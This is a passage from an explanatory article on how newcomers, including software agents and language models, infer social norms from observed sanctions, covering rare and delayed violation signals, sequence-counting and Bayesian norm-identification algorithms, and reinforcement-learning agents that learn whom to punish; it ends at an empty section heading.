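# Learning norms from violation signals: rare violations, delayed signals and signals that newcomers do not recognise

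## Norms, sanctions and what a newcomer has to learn

Norm identification is the task of working out which norms hold in a society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as the rules of a group that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and says that social sanctions typically keep them in place. People work out norms whenever they start a job or move abroad. Software agents have to do the same when they enter a society that their designers did not plan, and the field that studies such agents, normative multi-agent systems, has developed many of the explicit methods for doing so. Several of these methods rely on observing whom others punish and for what. This works less well when almost everybody complies, when punishment comes long after the act, or when the newcomer does not recognise the punishment.

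### A newcomer in the park

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying Prohibition Norms in Agent Societies*, describe a woman, Divya Chandran, who has just joined Second Life, an online virtual world. She flies to a park, sees a soft-drink fountain and wants a cup. She does not know whether she may carry the drink around the park, or whether she can drop the empty cup for a robot to collect or has to find a bin. The norms may also be different in the next park, or may have changed in this one by the time she returns.

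A newcomer is any agent, human or artificial, that enters a society without knowing its norms. A norm against littering in a park is a prohibition, which a visitor breaks by doing something. Other norms are obligations, which people break by failing to do something, as when a customer doesn't tip in a restaurant where waiters expect it.

Another visitor drops an empty cup, and a bystander shouts at him. The shout is a sanction, a negative response by others to a violation. Sanctions range from frowns to fines, and they include refusing to answer someone or shutting them out. The shout also gives Divya, who is only looking on, evidence that the visitor broke a norm. A sanction is called a violation signal when it is treated as an observable event from which an onlooker can infer that somebody broke a norm.

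Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation*, use this informative side to distinguish sanctions from mere punishment. Both make the violator worse off, but a sanction also lets the violator and the public know that the act broke a norm. Andrighetto and colleagues cite simulations in which norms spread faster, and order took fewer resources to maintain, when agents sanctioned violators than when they only punished them. Outside simulations, the two overlap so much that their effects are hard to measure separately. People can also learn about a norm without anyone being punished. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, give the example of someone remarking to a friend that the prime minister's conduct was inappropriate. The prime minister never hears the remark and suffers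 nothing, but the friend learns something about how people expect prime ministers to behave.

### Why nobody simply hands over the norms

A park could post its norms on a sign, but such signs are rare, as Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) point out in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, and people may state norms to each other aloud even more rarely. A sign also could not state every norm. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, such as laws, which people can state precisely, from implicit norms, which guide behaviour but are hard to put into words. For example, most people stand the right distance from someone they are talking to but could not give that distance in centimetres.

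A newcomer also faces a large number of norms. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reading the Room* that communities class almost every behaviour as acceptable or not, so the freedom to choose one's own books is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous ones. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named were specific to the scene. A full list would therefore have to cover each scene separately, and most of it would be irrelevant to someone who only wants to know about a paper cup.

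Even written norms may be hard to communicate to newcomers. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) mention limited bandwidth, which can make it hard to send a large set of norms to every arriving agent, and the lack of a shared ontology, a common set of concepts for describing the world. For example, a rule about litter is not much use to an agent that has no concept of litter and sees only objects on the ground.

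The list also goes out of date, because norms change as members come and go. Wynn and colleagues cite work in which norms emerged and shifted within a single episode of repeated interaction. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which the whole group switched to a minority's convention once that minority exceeded roughly a quarter of the members. Telling newcomers the norms is still useful, but a newcomer who has read every sign will have some norms left to find out.

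### Experience, observation and communication

Andrighetto and colleagues name three ways of learning a norm: doing, observing and communicating. Divya can drop her cup and get shouted at, she can watch somebody else drop one, or a member can tell her the norm, whether or not she asks.

A newcomer who learns from her own experience has the best view of what she did just before the shout, but she has to commit a violation each time. Malle and colleagues object to machines learning this way because they do not want a robot to find out what people mind by trying things out on them. Watching others spares the newcomer those violations, but somebody else has to misbehave where she can see it. Learning from what others tell her has other problems, including that the informant may lie. A newcomer can combine these routes, though many simulations have used only one of them. Andrighetto and colleagues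 note that most studies of how norms emerge relied on simple games in which agents learned by doing. The agent that Savarimuthu and colleagues designed watches first, forms candidate norms (norms it considers but has not yet accepted), and then asks a neighbour whether a particular one holds.

Current language models rely heavily on their own violations to learn norms, which is a problem wherever violations matter. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a model-driven newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar setting among scripted agents, and gave it 200 steps to learn the hidden, deliberately arbitrary norm they followed. The newcomer's beliefs about the norm improved most after its own violations, less after violations by others, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that nobody might move within six cells of a member of another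 group. It kept this belief after watching 173 such moves go unpunished, and changed it only after a penalty for a move of its own. Human participants in the same environment mostly reported that they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own experience. These self-reports show only how people thought they had learned, but the contrast with the models is large.

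### From a violation to a lesson

Savarimuthu and colleagues give a short log of what an observer in the park might record. Agent A eats at time 1 and litters at time 2. Agent B moves at time 3, A moves at time 4, and at time 5 B sanctions A. For an onlooker to get from these five events to a norm against littering, a chain of five links has to hold:

1. A violation happens. A drops the litter.
2. Someone sanctions it. B minds, and is willing to shout.
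3. The newcomer sees the sanction. In the simulated park, agents can observe only what happens within a certain distance.
4. The newcomer recognises it as a sanction, and not as a greeting or a private quarrel.
5. The newcomer ties it to the right act, which is the littering and not the eating or the walking.

The losses at each step multiply. In an invented but plausible example, visitors have 1,000 opportunities to litter and 98% comply, which leaves 20 violations. Bystanders sanction half of these, so there are 10 sanctions. The newcomer is near enough to see 3, recognises 2 as sanctions, and connects 1 to the right act. The newcomer therefore gets one lesson from 1,000 occasions. If compliance rose to 99.8% and everything else stayed the same, one lesson would take 10,000 occasions.

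When violations are rare, newcomers get few signals to learn from, and better observation or inference cannot make up for the shortage. Oren and Meneguzzi call learning from violation signals difficult, "if not impossible", when agents largely comply. Malle and colleagues add that members express disapproval less often in societies with high compliance, yet these are the societies in which one would want an artificial agent to learn norms.

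Newcomers cannot learn from unfamiliar signals if they do not recognise them as sanctions. Savarimuthu and colleagues assume that their agent has a filter that classifies yelling and head-shaking as sanctions, and they acknowledge that such a filter is difficult to build. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) relies on the same assumption in its more general conjecture that newcomers will adopt a population's existing norms, provided they understand which actions are sanctions. That is a lot to assume, because Leibo and colleagues hold in the same paper that what counts as a sanction depends on convention. Ostracism may be nearly universal, but an offensive hand gesture has force only where people collectively treat it as offensive. Many sanctions are also faint. In the experiments of Wynn and colleagues, a community of language models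 shared its reasoning with a newcomer only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as using the made-up word "brimble" in place of "because". A newcomer that broke the norm received only the words "No response.", which it could easily mistake for a technical fault.

Delay makes it harder to tell which act a sanction is for. In the park log, A did three things before B shouted, so any of the three could be the violation. If fifty time steps separated the littering from the shout, there could be dozens of candidates. An agent that remembers only the last 20 steps, a setting Savarimuthu and colleagues use as an illustration, would no longer have a record of the littering. Obligations make the search harder still, because the newcomer has to identify one missing action among the countless actions that did not happen.

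The chain can also fail because nobody sanctions the violation or because the newcomer does not see the sanction. In either case, the newcomer does not learn the norm. A newcomer who links the shout to the wrong act is arguably worse off, because they leave the park believing that eating is banned.

Newcomers can fail to learn a norm even when they see violations punished immediately. Li and colleagues made the norm's signals as easy to learn from as they could. At least one scripted agent broke the norm in each learning period, and every violation drew an immediate public sanction, with a red X marking the offender. In the tests that followed, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes on the layout where it had learned. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of episodes, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came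 from not knowing the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. The agents still had to infer a general rule from the punished acts. An agent that receives a red X on entering a cell may have chosen the wrong place, come from the wrong direction or jumped a queue, and the mark looks the same in each case.

### Whether a norm needs sanctions at all

The discussion above treats sanctions as evidence of norms. Some researchers hold that they are more than evidence, and this disagreement matters for norms that nobody breaks.

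Savarimuthu and colleagues use sanctions to distinguish norms from conventions, which are mere regularities in behaviour, such as driving on the left in ancient Rome. They concede that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Leibo and colleagues take a similar but stronger view, that calling an action normative means that a conventional pattern of sanctioning in the community backs it. Li and colleagues build the idea into their test environment, where a norm is a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions.

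Malle and colleagues see no need to include sanctions in the definition of a norm. They define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that each other follow it. The mutual demand separates norms from popular habits. For example, many people put milk in their coffee without requiring others to do so, but they do require one another to queue for coffee. Violating such demands often leads to sanctions, but in their view a norm that a community has never needed sanctions to uphold is still a norm.

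Suppose that nobody ever litters in Divya's park. The sanction-based view can be read in two ways. If a norm exists only where sanctions actually occur, the park has only a convention, which seems wrong if the regulars would sanction Divya for dropping her cup. If it is enough that a violation *would* draw a sanction, the park has a norm, but one that produces no violation signals. The wording of Savarimuthu and colleagues fits the second reading, since they write that an agent that breaks a norm "could be" subject to a sanction. However, the agent they designed behaves as if the first were true, because it re-examines its norms at intervals and deletes any for which it finds no evidence of sanctions. They recognise that the sanctions may have stopped because nobody is left who punishes or because everyone has internalised the norm, and that in the latter case the agent that deletes it may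 offend, get punished and have to learn it again. That is tolerable in a simulated park, but would be less so for a norm whose violation does real damage.

Malle and colleagues hold that the norm in the spotless park exists as long as people demand it of each other. The absence of sanctions is not evidence against the norm, and a newcomer should look for other signs of the demand. Besides disapproval, they list explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour and the consequences of behaviour. If everyone does something they would rather not do, such as waiting in line, that suggests a norm even when nobody is scolded. Prohibitions leave less evidence of this kind, because there is usually nothing to see when people comply.

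The two views differ most sharply over a norm that people do break, and that others expect them to follow, but whose violation never draws a response. Malle and colleagues would still count it as a norm, but Savarimuthu and colleagues would not, and a newcomer could not discover it by watching for sanctions. In the spotless park, both sides can agree that the norm exists, provided that a violation would draw a sanction. Divya has the same problem under either view, because she would hear no shouting whether everyone kept the norm or the park had never had one, though the amount of litter would differ.

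## How an agent infers a norm from the sanctions it sees

After Divya sees bystanders shout at several visitors, she still has to work out what those visitors did wrong. Savarimuthu and colleagues treat this as a counting problem. Their agent looks at what each punished visitor did just before the sanction and searches for actions that recur. Their algorithm, Prohibition Norm Identification, adapts the kind of data-mining method used to find products that people often buy together, such as nappies and beer.

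### Counting what comes before a sanction

The algorithm works in five steps:

1. The agent records the actions it sees, with the time and the agent that performed each one.
2. It picks out the sanctions with its ready-made filter.
3. For each sanction, it cuts out the last few actions that came before. The number of actions is the window size, and each excerpt is called an episode.
4. It works out the share of episodes that contain each action or sequence of actions.
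5. It keeps every sequence whose share reaches a threshold. These sequences are its candidate norms.

The agent counts single actions first, then pairs, then longer sequences up to the window size. It tries a pair only if both actions passed the threshold. This saves work without missing any pair that could pass, because a pair cannot occur in more episodes than either of its actions. The agent also tries repetitions, since someone in a park might be punished only for dropping a second piece of litter.

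Savarimuthu and colleagues work through an example with ten sanctions and a window of three actions. The visitor ate, littered and ate again in three episodes; ate, littered and moved in two; littered, ate and littered again in two; moved, ate and littered in two; and ate twice and then littered in one. The table shows how many episodes contain each sequence as an unbroken run, and whether the agent keeps that sequence at each of three thresholds.

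| Sequence | Episodes | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 10 | kept | kept | kept |
| litter | 10 | kept | kept | kept |
| eat, litter | 10 | kept | kept | kept |
| litter, eat | 5 | kept | kept | – |
| move | 4 | kept | – | – |
| eat, litter, eat | 3 | kept | – | – |
| litter, eat, litter | 2 | – | – | – |
| eat, eat | 1 | – | – | – |
| litter, litter | 0 | – | – | – |

At 25% the agent has six candidates, including a ban on moving. At 50% it has four, and at 100% it has three. (The paper's formula divides by the number of events, but its figures only come out if one divides by the number of episodes.)

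A simulation with 100 agents, four of whom punished littering, gave similar results. One agent, again with a window of three, found seven candidates at 25%, five at 50%, and the same three as in the example at 100%. The shares it calculated were all multiples of 25%, as they would be if it had seen only four sanctions. In that case, a 25% threshold would have accepted any sequence that came before even one sanction.

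### Why eating looks forbidden

Eating stays on the list even at the highest possible threshold, 100%, because in all ten episodes the visitor ate just before littering. This is to be expected, since people who drop food wrappers have usually just eaten. The algorithm finds whatever regularly comes before punishment, which includes the cause of the punishment and anything that regularly accompanies that cause.

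The episodes leave out the evidence that eating is not a violation. Suppose that forty other visitors ate, put their rubbish in a bin and were not sanctioned. Then only ten of the fifty visitors who ate were sanctioned, compared with all ten who littered. The algorithm does not make this comparison, because it discards everything that did not lead up to a sanction. It calculates the share of sanctions that followed eating (100%), but the share of eaters who were sanctioned (20%) would be more useful. The agent has to ask a neighbour which of the remaining candidates is the real norm.

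A different window can help, but only by luck, because the best window depends on how quickly bystanders react, which a newcomer does not know. If the agent keeps only the last two actions of the same ten episodes, littering occurs in all ten but eating in only eight, so a 100% threshold selects only littering. If it keeps only the last action, littering occurs in five episodes, eating in three and moving in two, so no action reaches the threshold.

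A short window also rules out some norms, because no candidate can be longer than the window. Savarimuthu and colleagues mention an auction house that forbids anyone who has won three items of the same type in a row from bidding for a fourth. An agent with a window of three could not represent this norm, because breaking it takes four actions. A longer window would solve that problem but give the agent more candidates to sort through.

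The threshold also causes a problem when a society has several norms. It applies to the share of all sanctions, so frequent sanctions for one norm make the others harder to detect. Suppose that 80% of the sanctions in a park are for littering and 20% are for feeding the ducks, and that nobody does both. An agent with a threshold of 50% will not consider a norm against feeding the ducks, however reliably people enforce it.

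Savarimuthu and colleagues let their agent adjust its threshold. The threshold starts at 50%, drops by five points when the agent finds no norm, and rises by five when the agent's norms stay the same. Lowering the threshold helps an agent that has found nothing, but an agent that has already found the littering norm will raise its threshold, which makes the duck norm even harder to find. In one of their simulations, some agents punished 25% of the littering and others punished 5% of the eating. An observer who moved into a society with both kinds of punisher found both norms, but found the littering norm first because sanctions for littering were more frequent.

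### The tip that nobody left

Obligations need a different method. If a customer orders, eats, pays and leaves, and the waiter shouts at him for not tipping, the log of his visit contains no tip for the agent to count. Because paying and leaving come before every sanction, the prohibition algorithm would wrongly include a ban on paying among its candidates. Savarimuthu and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent looking for both kinds of norm identify the obligations first.

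The same team's Obligation Norm Inference algorithm gets around the problem by using the unpunished episodes. It extracts the common sequences from the punished episodes as before, then searches the unpunished ones for the same sequences with something added. In the team's example of ten episodes, every punished customer paid and then left. Two of the six unpunished episodes also contain paying and leaving, but in both the customer tipped in between. The agent therefore adds "customers must tip after paying" to its candidate norms.

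The prohibition algorithm makes no comparison of this kind. Even with the comparison, an agent cannot distinguish a required action from one that merely accompanies it. If both customers who tipped had also thanked the waiter, thanking would look just as obligatory as tipping. To tell the two apart, the agent would have to see someone tip without thanking the waiter, or thank the waiter without tipping.

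The team tested the algorithm in a simulated restaurant with 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not, and 4 waiters who punished some of those who did not. With a window of one action, tipping was the only candidate in 5% of the agent's attempts to infer a norm, and the agent missed tipping completely in 30%. With a window of five, tipping was the only candidate in 85%. A window of ten did no better than a window of five, because a visit has at most five different actions before the sanction.

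In this restaurant, a longer window reduced the number of candidates from about four per attempt to one. Each visit is short and follows a fixed order, so seeing more of a visit narrows down what is missing. The number of candidates also depended on two thresholds, one for the sequences that come before sanctions and one for the comparison with unpunished visits. In a separate test, the agent produced 9 candidates with both at 100% and 57 with both at 50%.

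According to *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020), most work on norm learning up to then had inferred norms only from simulated societies, with a few exceptions such as studies of open-source software projects. These simulated societies are small, every action in them has a name, and each agent does one thing at a time.

### Learning to punish like everyone else

The agents in the park and the restaurant receive observations as ready-made labels, such as "eat" or "litter", whereas those in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) learn from images. They use reinforcement learning, which means they try out actions and gradually come to favour those that bring reward. In this design, called the Classifier Norm Model, each agent has a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove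 of what another agent has been doing, and the agent is rewarded for punishing others in line with that prediction.

The agents punish each other with a beam, which the researchers call zapping. Whenever one agent has another in range, it has an opportunity to punish. If it zaps, this counts as disapproval, and if it does not, this counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all such opportunities in the group, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it zapped. It trains its own classifier on this record by minimising the loss

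$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\Big[z_k \log \Psi(c_k) + (1-z_k)\log\big(1-\Psi(c_k)\big)\Big]$$

where $M$ is the number of opportunities, $c_k$ is what the potential punisher saw at opportunity $k$, $z_k$ is 1 if it zapped and 0 if it did not, and $\Psi(c_k)$ is the classifier's predicted probability of a zap. If the classifier gives a zap a probability of 90% and the zap happens, that opportunity adds 0.11 to the sum. If the classifier gave it only 10%, it adds 2.30.

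Because the record includes unpunished behaviour, the classifier can compare it with punished behaviour. Vinitsky and colleagues gave the zaps and the non-zaps equal total weight in training, so a prediction above 0.5 roughly means that the scene is more typical of punished moments than of unpunished ones. Eating in the park would not stand out by this measure if unpunished visitors ate just as much.

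An agent that zaps another receives a bonus if its classifier's prediction is at least 0.5, and a penalty if the prediction is lower. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus. In one game, the bonus was 0.2 and the penalty 0.4, while eating a berry was worth 1 or 2. Agents get no bonus for obeying a norm, but they learn to comply to avoid being zapped. A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes the target from the game for a while.

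Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone does better if the group plants a single colour. But half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. In *Clean Up with Startup Problem*, agents eat apples, which grow well only if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. Here too, each agent does best if the others do the cleaning.

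In both games, groups with the Classifier Norm Model coordinated better than groups of ordinary reinforcement-learning agents. Over 20 runs of the berry game, the most common colour covered more than half of the field on average, and the agents earned more even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. Over 10 runs of the pollution game, they tended to settle on one kind of pollution and again earned more. They zapped each other at least as often as the ordinary agents did, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they zapped.

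The researchers explain this as a bandwagon effect. If early zaps happen to hit one kind of behaviour slightly more often, the classifiers learn the pattern, the bonus encourages other agents to join in, and a norm forms. The norm does not have to be good. Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred.

Further tests in the pollution game showed how much the model depends on the sanctions available to it. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they witnessed themselves earned less than agents with the full public record, though still more than the ordinary agents. When the classifiers kept learning throughout, earnings rose early and then quickly fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and forgets that the group disapproves, much as the park agent deletes norms when sanctions stop.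 Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this by freezing the classifiers after a fixed number of steps, which also prevents them from learning new norms.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) compares these agents to self-driving cars that learn a new town's norms from other cars' honking. The experiments show that norms can form when all the agents start learning at the same time, in a group that has no norms yet, and train for hundreds of millions of steps. A car arriving in a new town has to learn existing norms, and quickly, so the comparison is a little generous. The method in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) is closer to what a newcomer needs. Its agents reason about explicit candidate rules and learn from orders of magnitude fewer observations than agents that rely mainly on trial and error.

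In ordinary reinforcement learning, a punishment is a number that lowers the reward of the agent that receives it, so it is hard to explain how bystanders learn. The Classifier Norm Model addresses this by adding a public record. Leibo and colleagues instead treat the sanction itself as a message to everyone who learns of it.

Recent results from Li and colleagues suggest that agents learn little from penalties alone. Besides testing language models, they trained a separate conventional reinforcement-learning agent for each norm for a million steps. The better of the two versions completed its task without a violation in only 12.7% of episodes on the layout where it had trained. They also fine-tuned a small language model and tested it on new norms. It scored 0% before training, 0% after learning to judge other agents' actions, 2.0% after learning to choose permissible actions itself, and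 13.7% after learning to do both. The Classifier Norm Model combines judging and acting in a similar way. Even after this training, the language model hardly ever changed its beliefs about a norm after watching other agents.

### Shared assumptions

All of these methods need many sanctions to learn from. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), two of whom helped design the park agent, acknowledge this limit in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*. The simulations provided many opportunities for sanctions. Nearly half of the agents in the park littered, and nearly half of the customers in the restaurant did not tip. In the berry game, a single batch of training data could contain up to 1,600 opportunities to punish.

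The sanction also has to come while the agent still has evidence of the violation. Savarimuthu and colleagues give the example of a speeding ticket that arrives two days later. They believe that most sanctions for breaking social norms are immediate, which is plausible for shouting but less so for gossip or a lost invitation. The Classifier Norm Model has an even shorter window, since its classifier uses a single image. This works because the games colour each agent according to the berry it last planted or the pollution it last cleaned up, and turn it grey if it has only been eating. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child who has stolen a cookie and still has chocolate on their face, but few real violations leave such a visible trace.

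Finally, the agent has to know which events are sanctions before it knows any norms. The park agent has its filter for this, and Vinitsky and colleagues assume that their agents already know which events count as sanctions. They recognise that real signals are less clear, since drivers honk to warn others of danger as well as to scold them. Their games are ambiguous in a similar way, because an agent may zap a rival just to get to a berry first. That zap is still recorded publicly as disapproval, and every classifier in the group learns from it.

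## Rare violations: what few sanctions and long silence can show

Sanctions follow violations, so a newcomer who watches for sanctions gets less evidence of a norm when the society obeys it better. The size of this effect can be calculated with Cranefield and colleagues' formula for the weight of a sanction as evidence.

### What one step is worth

Cranefield and colleagues represent a society as a graph. Its nodes are states, such as places in a park, and agents follow paths from node to node. The learner records each path and marks the steps that drew a sanction. It then compares each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all, using three probabilities:

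- If an agent breaks the norm, somebody observes it with probability 0.99.
- An observer who sees a violation sanctions it with probability 0.99.
- After any step, somebody punishes the agent for reasons unrelated to norms, such as malice, with probability 0.01.

The chance that somebody both observes and sanctions a violation is $q = 0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801$. Writing $r = 0.01$ for unrelated punishment, the probability of a signal after a violation is

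$$r + (1-r)\,q = 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.9801 \approx 0.980$$

If there are no norms, only unrelated punishment occurs, so the probability of a signal after any step is 0.01. The learner multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second. The same calculation for steps without a signal completes the table.

| Under the candidate norm, the step is | Signal | No signal |
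|---|---|---|
| a violation | 0.980 / 0.01 ≈ 98 | 0.0197 / 0.99 ≈ 0.02 |
| compliant | 0.01 / 0.01 = 1 | 0.99 / 0.99 = 1 |

In the experiments, every candidate norm starts at odds of 0.5, or 1 to 2. From there, one sanctioned act of littering raises the odds of a norm against littering to 49 to 1, and one unsanctioned act lowers them to about 1 to 100. The odds stay at 0.5 if visitors carry their cups to a bin, no matter how many do so. Because compliance doesn't change the odds in this calculation, Cranefield and colleagues add a separate likelihood based on the plans that agents choose.

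An ignored violation nearly cancels out a sanctioned one only where enforcement is close to perfect. In general, a sanctioned violation multiplies the odds by $1 + (1-r)q/r$ and an ignored one by $1-q$. If one violation in ten draws a visible sanction, these factors are 10.9 and 0.9, so it takes 23 ignored violations to cancel out one sanctioned one.

The model treats these probabilities as known, but a newcomer would have to guess them, and a bad guess can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose Divya assumes near-perfect enforcement in a park where bystanders shout at only one litterer in ten. After ten acts of littering, she will typically have multiplied her odds that a norm exists by 98 once and by 0.02 nine times. She will be almost certain that the park has no norm against littering, although it has one.

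### How long a newcomer has to wait

If 1% of paths contain a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ paths is $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% at 299 paths, so a newcomer needs to see about 300 paths for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If only one violation in ten draws a visible sanction, she needs about 3,000 paths for the same chance of seeing a sanction. As a rule of thumb, the number of paths needed for a 95% chance of seeing a rare event is three divided by the event's rate.

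If Divya can follow 50 visitors an hour, 300 paths take her six hours and 3,000 take her sixty. Even after sixty hours, she may have heard only one shout. The counting method of Savarimuthu and colleagues looks for acts that recur before sanctions, so it needs several sanctions. Divya would have to follow about 6,300 paths for a 95% chance of at least three. Cranefield and colleagues gave their learner 100 paths from agents that disregarded the norms 1% of the time. More than a third of such batches would contain no violations.

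If every member of a community complies with a norm, a newcomer never sees anyone else sanctioned for breaking it. In the community that Wynn and colleagues built, every member follows the hidden norm in every debate. A newcomer therefore sees no violations or sanctions in the rounds when it only watches, and it can get a violation signal only by committing a violation itself. A newcomer that simply kept a record of its last ten debates was largely unable to follow the norms, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet. The lack of sanctions cannot be the whole explanation, because the record also included correct uses of the norm, and newcomers did much better with an added component for working out what the norm was.

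### When most signals are false alarms

Rare violations also make each signal less reliable. Unrelated punishments occur at the same rate however well people behave, so as violations become rarer, these punishments make up a larger share of the signals a newcomer sees. The table uses the probabilities from Cranefield and colleagues.

| Share of steps that are violations | Steps for a 95% chance of at least one violation | Share of signals that fall on a violation |
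|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 92% |
| 1% | 299 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1% |

In the third row, 1,000 steps include one violation, which almost certainly draws a signal, and 999 compliant steps, which together draw about ten signals. Only about one signal in eleven is therefore caused by a violation.

The park agent would fail here because it at first considers only acts that occur before at least half of all sanctions. If violations of a norm caused only 9% of the signals, the forbidden act would fall far below that threshold unless it also happened to come before many of the unrelated signals.

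The Bayesian learner copes better because it also counts acts that go unpunished. If somebody shouts, for personal reasons, at a visitor who is feeding the ducks, the learner's odds that a norm forbids feeding ducks rise by a factor of 98. After two more visitors feed the ducks in peace, the odds fall to about 4% of their value before the shouting. If nobody else feeds the ducks, the learner gets no evidence to correct its mistake. False prohibitions therefore last longest for acts that people rarely do. An act may also be rare because a real norm forbids it, so the learner has most trouble telling false prohibitions from real ones when the act is rare.

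### Three readings of silence

If a newcomer watches for weeks without seeing a sanction, there may be no norm, there may be a norm that everyone follows, or there may be a norm that people have stopped enforcing, though some may still care about it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists detecting prohibitions without enforcement among its research questions on norm identification.

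An experiment in *Identifying Prohibition Norms in Agent Societies* incidentally produced two societies without sanctions. Savarimuthu and colleagues let agents choose between the societies according to how satisfied they were in each. Only one society had punishers. Litterers lost satisfaction when punished, and non-litterers lost it when they saw littering. After about 160 steps the litterers had moved to the society without punishers, and by step 350 all the non-litterers had gathered in the other. Nobody was punished in either society after that, because the litterers no longer lived among punishers.

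These agents were choosing where to live and did not try to infer norms. But an observer who recorded only sanctions would have had the same empty record for both societies, while one who also recorded litter could have told them apart. By the formula of Cranefield and colleagues, each ignored act of littering divides the odds of a norm by about 50, whereas silence in a clean park leaves them unchanged. Recording litter still does not separate all three readings. Ignored littering looks the same whether the park never had a norm or people have given up enforcing it, and a clean park may have a strict norm or visitors with nothing to throw away.

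The park agent deletes any norm for which it stops finding sanctions, so it does not make even the distinction that litter allows. It never stops checking its norms, but the interval between checks starts at five steps and lengthens while the norms stay the same, so it checks long-established norms less often.

Savarimuthu and colleagues followed the results in a simulation with 50 agents, four societies and four punishers who moved between them. In one society, the agent who punished eating left at about step 440 and the agent who punished littering left at about step 463. By step 560, no agent there held a norm against either. In another, the only punisher left at about step 164, and the norm against littering had vanished by step 200. The norms disappeared partly because agents deleted them and partly because agents who knew them moved away and others arrived knowing none.

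Deletion was reasonable in these two societies because the punishers had gone. But as Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge, the agent would also delete a norm that everyone had internalised. If everyone else complied, the agent would probably have to break the norm to learn it again.

A longer memory helps to some extent. In a further experiment, agents either forgot a society's norms when they left or remembered them for when they returned. On average, 77% of agents knew the norm when memories were kept, compared with 47% when they were not, because returning agents who remembered a norm could immediately ask whether it still held. However, Savarimuthu and colleagues note that old records may be of little use when punishers move around and the norms change.

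An agent could instead delete a norm only after seeing people break it without being punished. It would then keep the norm against littering in a clean park and drop it in a dirty one. This rule has a drawback too, since an agent that wrongly believed an unpopular activity was banned might never see anyone do it, and so might never drop the belief.

### Punishments that nobody has to carry out

A threat that deters everyone never has to be carried out, so nobody finds out whether it was real. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes how untested beliefs like this can persist in a game. Each player acts in the best way given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently, and players see nothing that contradicts them, however often they repeat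 the game.

If all the regulars at a park expect to be shouted at for littering, none of them litters, and the park stays spotless whether or not anyone would really shout. The last person willing to shout may have left years ago. A newcomer cannot tell by watching whether anyone still would, and asking the regulars would not help here either, because they don't know.

The regulars could find out by littering once. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) asks which false beliefs would survive if people were patient enough to run such experiments. It compares two superstitions. One is that lightning strikes criminals. The other, which the Code of Hammurabi relied on, is that the river drowns the guilty and spares the innocent. Under the code, a man accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, and if he escaped unhurt, the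 accuser was put to death.

The model in *Superstition and Rational Learning* has overlapping generations, and each person learns only from games they have played themselves. Young people who expect a long life commit a few crimes to see what happens. They discover that lightning is no more likely to strike criminals than anyone else, so they stop believing that it punishes crime.

The belief that the river spares the innocent lasts longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that punishment is a loss of 10, a crime brings a gain of 3, a false accusation brings a gain of 2, and the river drowns half of those who enter it. An accuser who names the guilty man expects to lose 5, because the man survives half the time and the accuser is then punished. Accusing an innocent man carries the same risk but brings a gain of 2, so the real expected loss is only 3. But an accuser who believes that the innocent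 always survive expects to lose 8, and so names the guilty man. Criminals can then expect to gain 3 and lose 5, which leaves them worse off than if they had not committed the crime.

A single false accusation could show that the belief is false, but people can accuse someone only after a crime, and crimes are rare. Even a patient accuser has little reason to risk making one to learn something that may never be useful again. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that false beliefs are more likely to persist when they concern events two or more steps away from what normally happens.

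The same reasoning applies to norms. Divya can test whether littering brings a shout by dropping one cup. It is harder for her to find out whether the other regulars will dislike a bystander who fails to shout at a litterer, because somebody has to litter first. In a clean park, people could be wrong for a very long time about how others treat those who don't enforce a norm.

The result for lightning also assumes that people are willing to experiment. Someone visiting the park for an afternoon has little to gain from experimenting, and Malle and colleagues do not want robots to learn norms by breaking them. A newcomer who never experiments is no more likely to correct a false belief about the shout than a false belief about the river, unless they see somebody else litter.

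### Bystanders who doubt what they saw

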